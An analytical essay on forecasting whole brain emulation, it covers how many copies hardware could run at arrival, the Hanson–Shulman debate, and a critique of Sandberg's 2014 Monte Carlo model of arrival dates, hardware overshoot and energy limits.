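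The number of copies on the first day depends mainly on how long the wait lasted. Computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, which affects both how many copies could run and whether anyone would pay for them. A copy on 55,000 H100-equivalents costs $110,000 an hour today. On the commodity trend that falls to $200 an hour, about what a senior professional costs, in roughly 2044. By 2048 it is $41. An emulation that arrived in 2030 would be a curiosity for rich sponsors, but the same emulation arriving in 2048 would be cheaper than the person it came from on its first day. (This assumes that memory gets cheaper as fast as arithmetic, which it hasn't done so far, so the crossing could come years later.)

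The same calculation applies if scanning is last. Late arrivals are sudden because the copies are cheap as well as possible.

Even so, a modelling-limited arrival may be less of a surprise than Hanson suggests. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can produce whole brain emulations without first producing partial ones, which will give AI developers dangerous capabilities. But partial emulations would also show everyone else that whole brain emulation was getting closer. Schons expects working emulations of flies or larval fish years before mice, and mice well before humans.

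Mouse emulation could still come only shortly before human emulation. If the missing piece is a rule for how synapses learn, and it proves correct in mice, a team with stored human scans could try it on them almost immediately. The gap between mouse and human emulation would then be the time needed to adapt the rule to human cells, perhaps a year or two, compared with a decade or more if computing were the bottleneck.

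Checking the result also takes time. Errors in the learning rules may show up only after weeks or months, and testing a year of experience takes a year unless the copy runs faster than real time. A careful team would run only a few copies during that year. The technology doesn't require such caution, though, and a team that feared a rival might fill its chips with copies as soon as one seemed to work.

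### How fast the owners of hardware would act

In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Shulman disagreed most sharply about what would happen once a copy cost less than the worker it could replace. Hanson expected the makers to start selling copies because the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators would take months or years to approve them, and employers would need time to reorganise. Shulman expected the leading project to use its copies to improve emulation instead. A government could give that project a large share of the country's server farms, and "many millions of copies" could then run in real time immediately.

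Shulman's estimate of millions of copies can be tested without knowing how much computing a brain needs. If a copy costs as much as the worker it replaces, the number of copies the hardware can run is its total rent divided by the wage. The world's 40 million H100-equivalents would rent for about $80 million an hour at $2 each. At a wage of $200 an hour, that pays for 400,000 copies. The United States, with about 72% of the chips, could run 290,000. Shulman's estimate is therefore about ten times too high for today's hardware, but a few more years of growth would close the gap.

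Shulman also set out how research might speed up. He let *s* be the researcher-years spent on emulation so far, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e

and e rises with s, because past research makes copies cheaper. If e grows in proportion to s, so that e = ks for some constant k, then s doubles every ln 2/(hk) years, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If e grows more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last. If e grows faster than s, progress accelerates without limit until something outside the equation stops it. Shulman's point was that steady growth requires a very particular relationship, and that a project which suddenly gets much more hardware could go from a crawl to an explosion.

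A project with 2,000 staff takes five years to accumulate 10,000 researcher-years, while a million copies of an emulation would take less than four days.

But four days of work by a million copies isn't equivalent to five years of work by 2,000 people. Shulman and Sandberg made this objection two years later, arguing that AI research depends on steps that have to happen in order. Emulation research has many such steps, including long tests of whether a copy that needs less computing stays sane. Shulman avoided the problem in 2008 by assuming copies that think thousands or even millions of times faster than people. On hardware like today's, a copy of the 2025 type could probably run at a few times real time at most, so a test that lasts one subjective year would still take months.

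Hanson objected on economic grounds that a firm good at making emulations won't necessarily be good at making cheaper ones, and that everyone else with money can invest in research too. He added that the firm loses rental income on each of its own copies that it uses for research. Yudkowsky answered that the firm still gets its researchers for less than its rivals pay. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money, and Shulman agreed, provided that lenders could trust the courts and that governments didn't seize the technology first.

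Most of that dispute is about who would own the copies. The number of copies depends on how quickly chips change owners. On that question, Shulman has the better argument if a state takes control, and Hanson does otherwise. Shulman thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm.

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is much more dangerous if processor time is easy to steal. Theft wouldn't help much at first, because an early copy needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips and would run too slowly to be useful on the same number of hacked machines scattered across the internet. Stealing computing would become practical if simplification or distillation let a copy run on a few chips.

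Both men were also describing a world without strong AI. Hanson said so in the debate, and *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. AI systems already do much professional work for thousands of times less than an emulation would cost. If that continues, the jump in research labour that Shulman described will already have happened with AI, and chip owners will have little commercial reason to run emulations instead. Hardware that could run millions of copies might then run far fewer.

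### From ten copies to a million

Suppose ten copies are running at the end of the first year, on 55,000 H100-equivalents each. The hardware devoted to emulations then grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does now, and better software halves the hardware needed per copy each year. The number of copies grows fivefold a year:

10 × 5^t = 1,000,000, so t = ln(100,000)/ln 5 ≈ 7.2 years

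The table changes these assumptions. The rows with 1.43-fold growth show what a fixed budget can buy on the commodity price trend.

| Yearly growth in hardware for emulations | Hardware needed per copy | Years from ten copies to a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.43 times | constant | 32 |
| 1.43 times | halves every year | 11 |
| 2.5 times | constant | 12.6 |
| 2.5 times | halves every year | 7.2 |
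| 2.5 times | falls a thousandfold once, early on | 5 |

Hanson estimates that a mature emulation economy would double every few weeks. He bases this on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on how growth sped up after farming and industry began. Going from ten emulations to a million takes 16.6 doublings, or about a year if each takes three weeks. But that rate requires factories that can build both computers and more factories with hardly any human labour. By comparison, the world's stock of AI chips currently takes about nine months to double.

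The seven-year case also depends on someone funding it. Ten copies cost about $10 billion a year at today's rental prices. If computing gets cheaper on the commodity trend and the hardware needed per copy halves every year, a copy still costs more than a $200-an-hour professional until about the sixth year. By then there are about 150,000 copies, which together cost roughly $270 billion a year. If no government or company is willing to spend that much before the copies can cover their own costs, growth will take closer to the 11 years expected on a fixed budget.

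## Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates and surplus hardware

In his 2014 working paper, Sandberg estimated how often computing, scanning or modelling would be the last of the three to be ready, and how much surplus hardware there would be by then. His *Monte Carlo* model drew a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculated the result, and repeated the process 100,000 times.

### One run, step by step

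Each run starts with five random draws:

1. **Level of detail.** The level comes from a normal distribution centred on level 5 (electrophysiology) with a standard deviation of one level. If draws are rounded to the nearest level, 87% are at levels 4 to 6. The roadmap's figures then give the computing power that one real-time copy needs, C.
2. **Budget.** The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, B. Each tenfold step is equally likely, so the middle budget is $32 million.
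3. **Price of computing.** The program picks a random sample of historical price data and fits an S-shaped curve to it. The curve gives the computing power a dollar buys in year t, M(t), which eventually levels off.
4. **Scanning date.** Serious research starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning works after a further delay, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation of 10 years. Negative draws count as positive.
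5. **Modelling date.** The clock starts at the same time as for scanning, but the delay has a standard deviation of 30 years.

Computing is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

arrival = max(computing date, scanning date, modelling date)

Sandberg measures surplus hardware by the *overshoot*, the number of real-time copies that a million dollars of computing can run when emulation arrives, or M(t) × 1,000,000 / C.

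Here is an example with invented draws. Suppose the price curve is

log₁₀ M(t) = 18 / (1 + e^(−(t − 2024)/25))

with M in FLOP/s per dollar. This curve is close to actual prices in 2026 and never exceeds 10^18. Suppose also that the budget is $100 million, research starts in 2026, and scanning takes 14 years. The first column below has level 5 and a modelling delay of 36 years. The other two columns each change one draw.

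| | First run | Level 4 instead of 5 | Modelling takes 20 years instead of 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP/s per copy | 10^22 | 10^18 | 10^22 |
| Computing ready | 2055 | 2030 | 2055 |
| Scanning ready | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Modelling ready | 2062 | 2062 | 2046 |
| Emulation arrives | 2062 | 2062 | 2055 |
| Last requirement | modelling | modelling | computing |
| Overshoot | 0.06 | 590 | 0.01 |

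In the first run, emulation arrives seven years after the computing is ready, but a million dollars buys only a seventeenth of a copy. The project's $100 million would run about six copies. Dropping one level of detail leaves the arrival date unchanged but multiplies the number of copies by 10,000.

### The dates

Among the runs in which emulation arrives, a quarter of the arrivals come before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% come before 2040. Computing is the last requirement to be met in 56% of these cases, modelling in 35% and scanning in 8%.

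People often quote the median without mentioning that it excludes runs in which computing never becomes cheap enough for emulation. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives emulation roughly a 50% chance by 2064 and credits the estimate to the 2008 roadmap, but the date comes from the 2014 model. Computing never becomes cheap enough in 20% of that model's runs, and counting them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40%. The 40% figure still assumes that the brain is computable and that a scan can capture whatever matters, because Sandberg left out the possibility that emulation is impossible for other reasons.

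Emulation may arrive early because the brain turns out to be simple, the project is well funded or quick, or computing gets cheap unusually fast. Late arrivals more often involve a brain that takes a great deal of computing to emulate. Emulation therefore tends to arrive earlier when scanning or modelling is the last requirement met than when computing is, so a large hardware overhang is possible even with a fairly early arrival.

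### How large the overshoot gets

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the overshoot must be between 0.001 and 1. The project's whole budget is then just enough to buy hardware for one copy, so a million dollars buys enough for a thousandth of a copy if the budget is a billion dollars, and for one copy if the budget is a million.

The overshoot has no such limit if scanning or modelling comes last. Sandberg plots all the arrivals and reports that the densest region, which contains half of them, has overshoots below 1,000. We can't infer much from that figure about a typical modelling-limited arrival, because 56% of the points are compute-limited and have overshoots of at most 1.

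He also reports that the "25% percentile" reaches several billion and the "10% percentile" 10^16, evidently counting from the top. It is unclear from his wording whether these percentiles cover every arrival or only those in which scanning or modelling comes last. If they cover every arrival, a quarter of all arrivals have an overshoot in the billions or more, which would be over half of those limited by scanning or modelling. If they cover only the arrivals limited by scanning or modelling, about 11% of all arrivals exceed several billion and 4% exceed 10^16. Sandberg is unsure how plausible the extreme cases are. They occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after hardware has been getting cheaper for decades.

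Overshoot is the number of copies a million dollars of hardware could run, not the number the whole world could run. A million dollars now buys about 38 H100-equivalents, so if a copy needs 55,000 of them, the overshoot today would be 0.0007, slightly below the bottom of the compute-limited range. The world's AI chips are worth about a trillion dollars, a million times as much, so they could run about 700 copies. With hardware of the same total value, a compute-limited arrival in the model would allow between 1,000 and a million copies worldwide, and an overshoot of 1,000 would allow a billion.

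Sandberg chose a million dollars because he thought an emulation would start to compete with human workers at roughly that price. Today's prices support this choice, since a million dollars of AI hardware rents for about $77 an hour. At an overshoot of about 0.4, running one emulation would therefore cost as much as hiring a professional at $200 an hour.

The same conversion allows a rough comparison with a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In response to the question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, 41 people have estimated what an hour of the first emulation's experience will cost. Their estimate is about $5,300, with a range from $90 to $236,000. If rents keep the same ratio to purchase prices, this implies an overshoot of about 0.015, with a range from 0.0003 to 0.9. The whole range is below one copy per million dollars, as in the model's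 compute-limited cases. However, the group is small, and the question covers only the first emulation.

### The price curve changes the answer

For his main results, Sandberg projected the price of computing from data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. An earlier version of the paper used a 2001 data set by the economist William Nordhaus, and a third variant replaces the S-curve with exponential growth, which never levels off.

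Sandberg's percentages for which requirement is met last must count only the runs in which emulation arrives. With Nordhaus's data, computing is last in 32% of cases but never becomes good enough in 51% of runs, so the 32% can't include those failures. The lower half of this table converts his figures into shares of all runs.

| | Koh and Magee, S-curve | Nordhaus, S-curve | Plain exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
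| A quarter of arrivals by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half of arrivals by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters of arrivals by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Computing never good enough | 20% | 51% | none |
| Computing last | 45% | 16% | most |
| Modelling last | 28% | 25% | few |
| Scanning last | 6% | 8% | few |

In each of the first two variants, computing either delays emulation or prevents it altogether in about two thirds of all runs. The published figures seem to show different main obstacles because they cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. Among those runs, computing is the last requirement met in 56% with one data set, while modelling is last in 51% with Nordhaus's. The main effect of using Nordhaus's data is that runs in which emulation would have arrived late end without it.

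Hanson criticised the Nordhaus version in his blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. The curves in that version approach their final level by about 2040, after which computing never gets cheaper. Hanson could accept that progress will slow, but he found it "crazy implausible" that it would stop forever while artificial computing still cost far more than a brain, which evolution has hardly optimised. He also objected that a project's budget never grows, which seems to imply that the economy stops growing too.

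The exponential variant removes the price floor, which makes eventual success certain in the model, but emulation arrives half a century later. Sandberg explains that a single exponential follows the long-term trend, which is slower than the progress since 2000. Computing is therefore usually the last requirement to be met, and overshoots are mild.

Actual prices fall between these variants. On the roadmap's commodity trend, which matches what AI hardware costs in 2026, a project with the middle budget of $32 million could afford level 5 in about 2058. The median arrival in the exponential variant is 57 years later. The main version makes computing too cheap in the long run. On its median curve, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) in 2100, about 700,000 times as much as on the commodity trend, if one instruction is equivalent to about one floating-point operation.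 The biggest overshoots depend on even steeper curves. At the top of the 90% interval, a dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second in 2100, which exceeds one of the physical limits Sandberg cites, about 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter.

There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than 10^27 MIPS, which he calls roughly the proteome level. The roadmap gives 10^26 FLOP/s for that level, or about 10^20 MIPS. The mistake could be only in the text, but if the program compared the roadmap's FLOP/s directly with prices in MIPS, it overestimated the hardware needed by a factor of a million.

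The number of failed runs makes this error seem possible. Even at the bottom of the 90% interval for 2100, a million dollars buys 1.3 × 10^15 MIPS, so the hardware to run a level 5 copy would cost about $8 million. Over two thirds of draws should be at level 5 or coarser, so far fewer than 20% of runs ought to fail. The results with Nordhaus's data don't settle whether the program contains the error. If it does, correcting it would bring the computing dates forward by decades, and computing would much less often be the last requirement met. In runs where scanning or modelling was already last, the overshoot would be a million times larger.

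### Energy

Sandberg also projected how much energy emulations would use. The number of computations per joule has grown steadily for decades, a trend known as Koomey's law, and he fitted S-curves to it as he had to prices. In most runs the first emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production in 2010. Energy could therefore hold back emulation, especially if computing is the last requirement met and emulation arrives early. If emulation arrives late because modelling was the last requirement met, copies may need very little power.

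None of this affects the arrival dates or the overshoot. The model leaves out the cost of electricity, and it draws the energy curve independently of the price curve, although computing would probably become cheaper and more energy-efficient at the same time.

Including energy would rule out many of the largest overshoots. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Even if each operation erased just one bit, which is optimistic, the hardware that a dollar buys in 2100 on the median price curve would draw at least 2 megawatts. Its electricity would cost about $220 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

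At the same limit, a level 5 copy draws at least 29 watts. With an overshoot of 10^16, a million dollars of hardware would use more power than Earth receives from the Sun. At level 3 it would use 29 gigawatts, over half of what the world's AI chips would draw at full capacity. The only way around the limit is *reversible computing*, which avoids erasing bits. Sandberg notes that many of his energy curves start to approach or pass the limit after 2050, when either computing becomes reversible or the trend slows down. Cooling the machines doesn't help much, because going from 300 to 3 degrees above absolute zero lowers the limit only a hundredfold, and the cooling itself takes energy.

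### What has changed since 2014

Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses and recommends taking its predictions "with a great deal of salt". Several of the guesses now look out of date, and they don't all err in the same direction.

The largest computing budget in the model is $1 billion, but the AI chips and networking at Colossus 2 alone would cost about $38 billion at current prices. On the commodity trend, a $38 billion budget would make level 5 affordable in about 2039 instead of 2049. This would reduce the overshoot in compute-limited cases, because the project could start while computing was still expensive. If the first copy cost $38 billion, a million dollars would run only 0.00003 of a copy. A larger computing budget makes no difference to the overshoot if scanning or modelling is the last technology to arrive.

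An emulation project probably won't get that much money, though. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts current AI spending at hundreds of billions of dollars and calls investment in emulation on that scale unlikely before human-level AI. AI spending matters more for the number of copies because it has created a large stock of chips that others could later use.

The model leaves out memory, which now limits emulation more than arithmetic does. A million dollars of AI hardware has enough arithmetic for 0.0026 of a copy at the roadmap's level 4, but enough fast memory for only 0.0004. Adding memory to the model would delay some arrivals and lower most of the large overshoots.

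The dates for scanning and modelling were probably too early. Twelve of the 30 years in which serious research was supposed to start have passed, and nobody has begun scanning human brains on an industrial scale. The closest project Schons describes is a US National Institutes of Health programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. If every starting year was equally likely, removing those twelve moves the average start from 2029 to about 2035. That delays scanning and modelling by about six years, during which the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys grows roughly ninefold on the commodity trend.

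The model also has no budget for scanning. In it, a project with a million dollars for computing can have a human scan as soon as the method works, whereas Schons puts the first human map at about $100 billion with today's equipment. Raising that much could take years, and hardware would keep improving in the meantime. However, in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome suggested that scanning could take under a year and cost less than $100 million. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly $3 to $4 billion that the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost, even if they worked at the necessary resolution.

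Respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that emulation would probably arrive in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all, but that AI could speed it up. In the 2014 model, progress in computing has no effect on scanning or modelling. In reality, a large supply of chips makes powerful AI more likely, and such AI could help with the neuroscience. If it finished the modelling quickly, an overhang would have less time to build up than in a run where modelling took until the 2060s. Sandberg also suggested linking scanning to modelling, since better scans would speed up neuroscience and vice versa.

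### Requirements the model leaves out

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063, almost the same date as Sandberg's median. They added a simulated body and surroundings to the requirements of scanning, modelling and computing. They built four scenarios from the two factors they considered most uncertain: whether engineers could build tiny probes to record from inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. In the scenario they judged most likely, emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. They didn't simulate arrival dates or calculate how many emulations hardware could run.

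They differ most from Sandberg on the probes, since he regards scanning as "basically engineering" and thus rarely the last requirement to be met. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) argues that emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and researchers will need to study large numbers of living synapses. Slicing and imaging a dead brain can't supply that information. In the 2014 model, waiting for the probes would mostly delay modelling, since researchers would need them to learn the rules by which synapses change. Methods that infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry might make the probes unnecessary, but so far these methods have worked only in small circuits.

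Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues more generally that most forecasts of emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, so they can miss a slow one. In a model where emulation arrives when the last requirement is met, adding a requirement can delay the arrival date but never bring it forward. If the added requirement is a kind of probe or a stain, hardware keeps getting cheaper during the delay and the overhang grows. If it is memory or bandwidth, there may be only enough hardware for one copy when emulation arrives.
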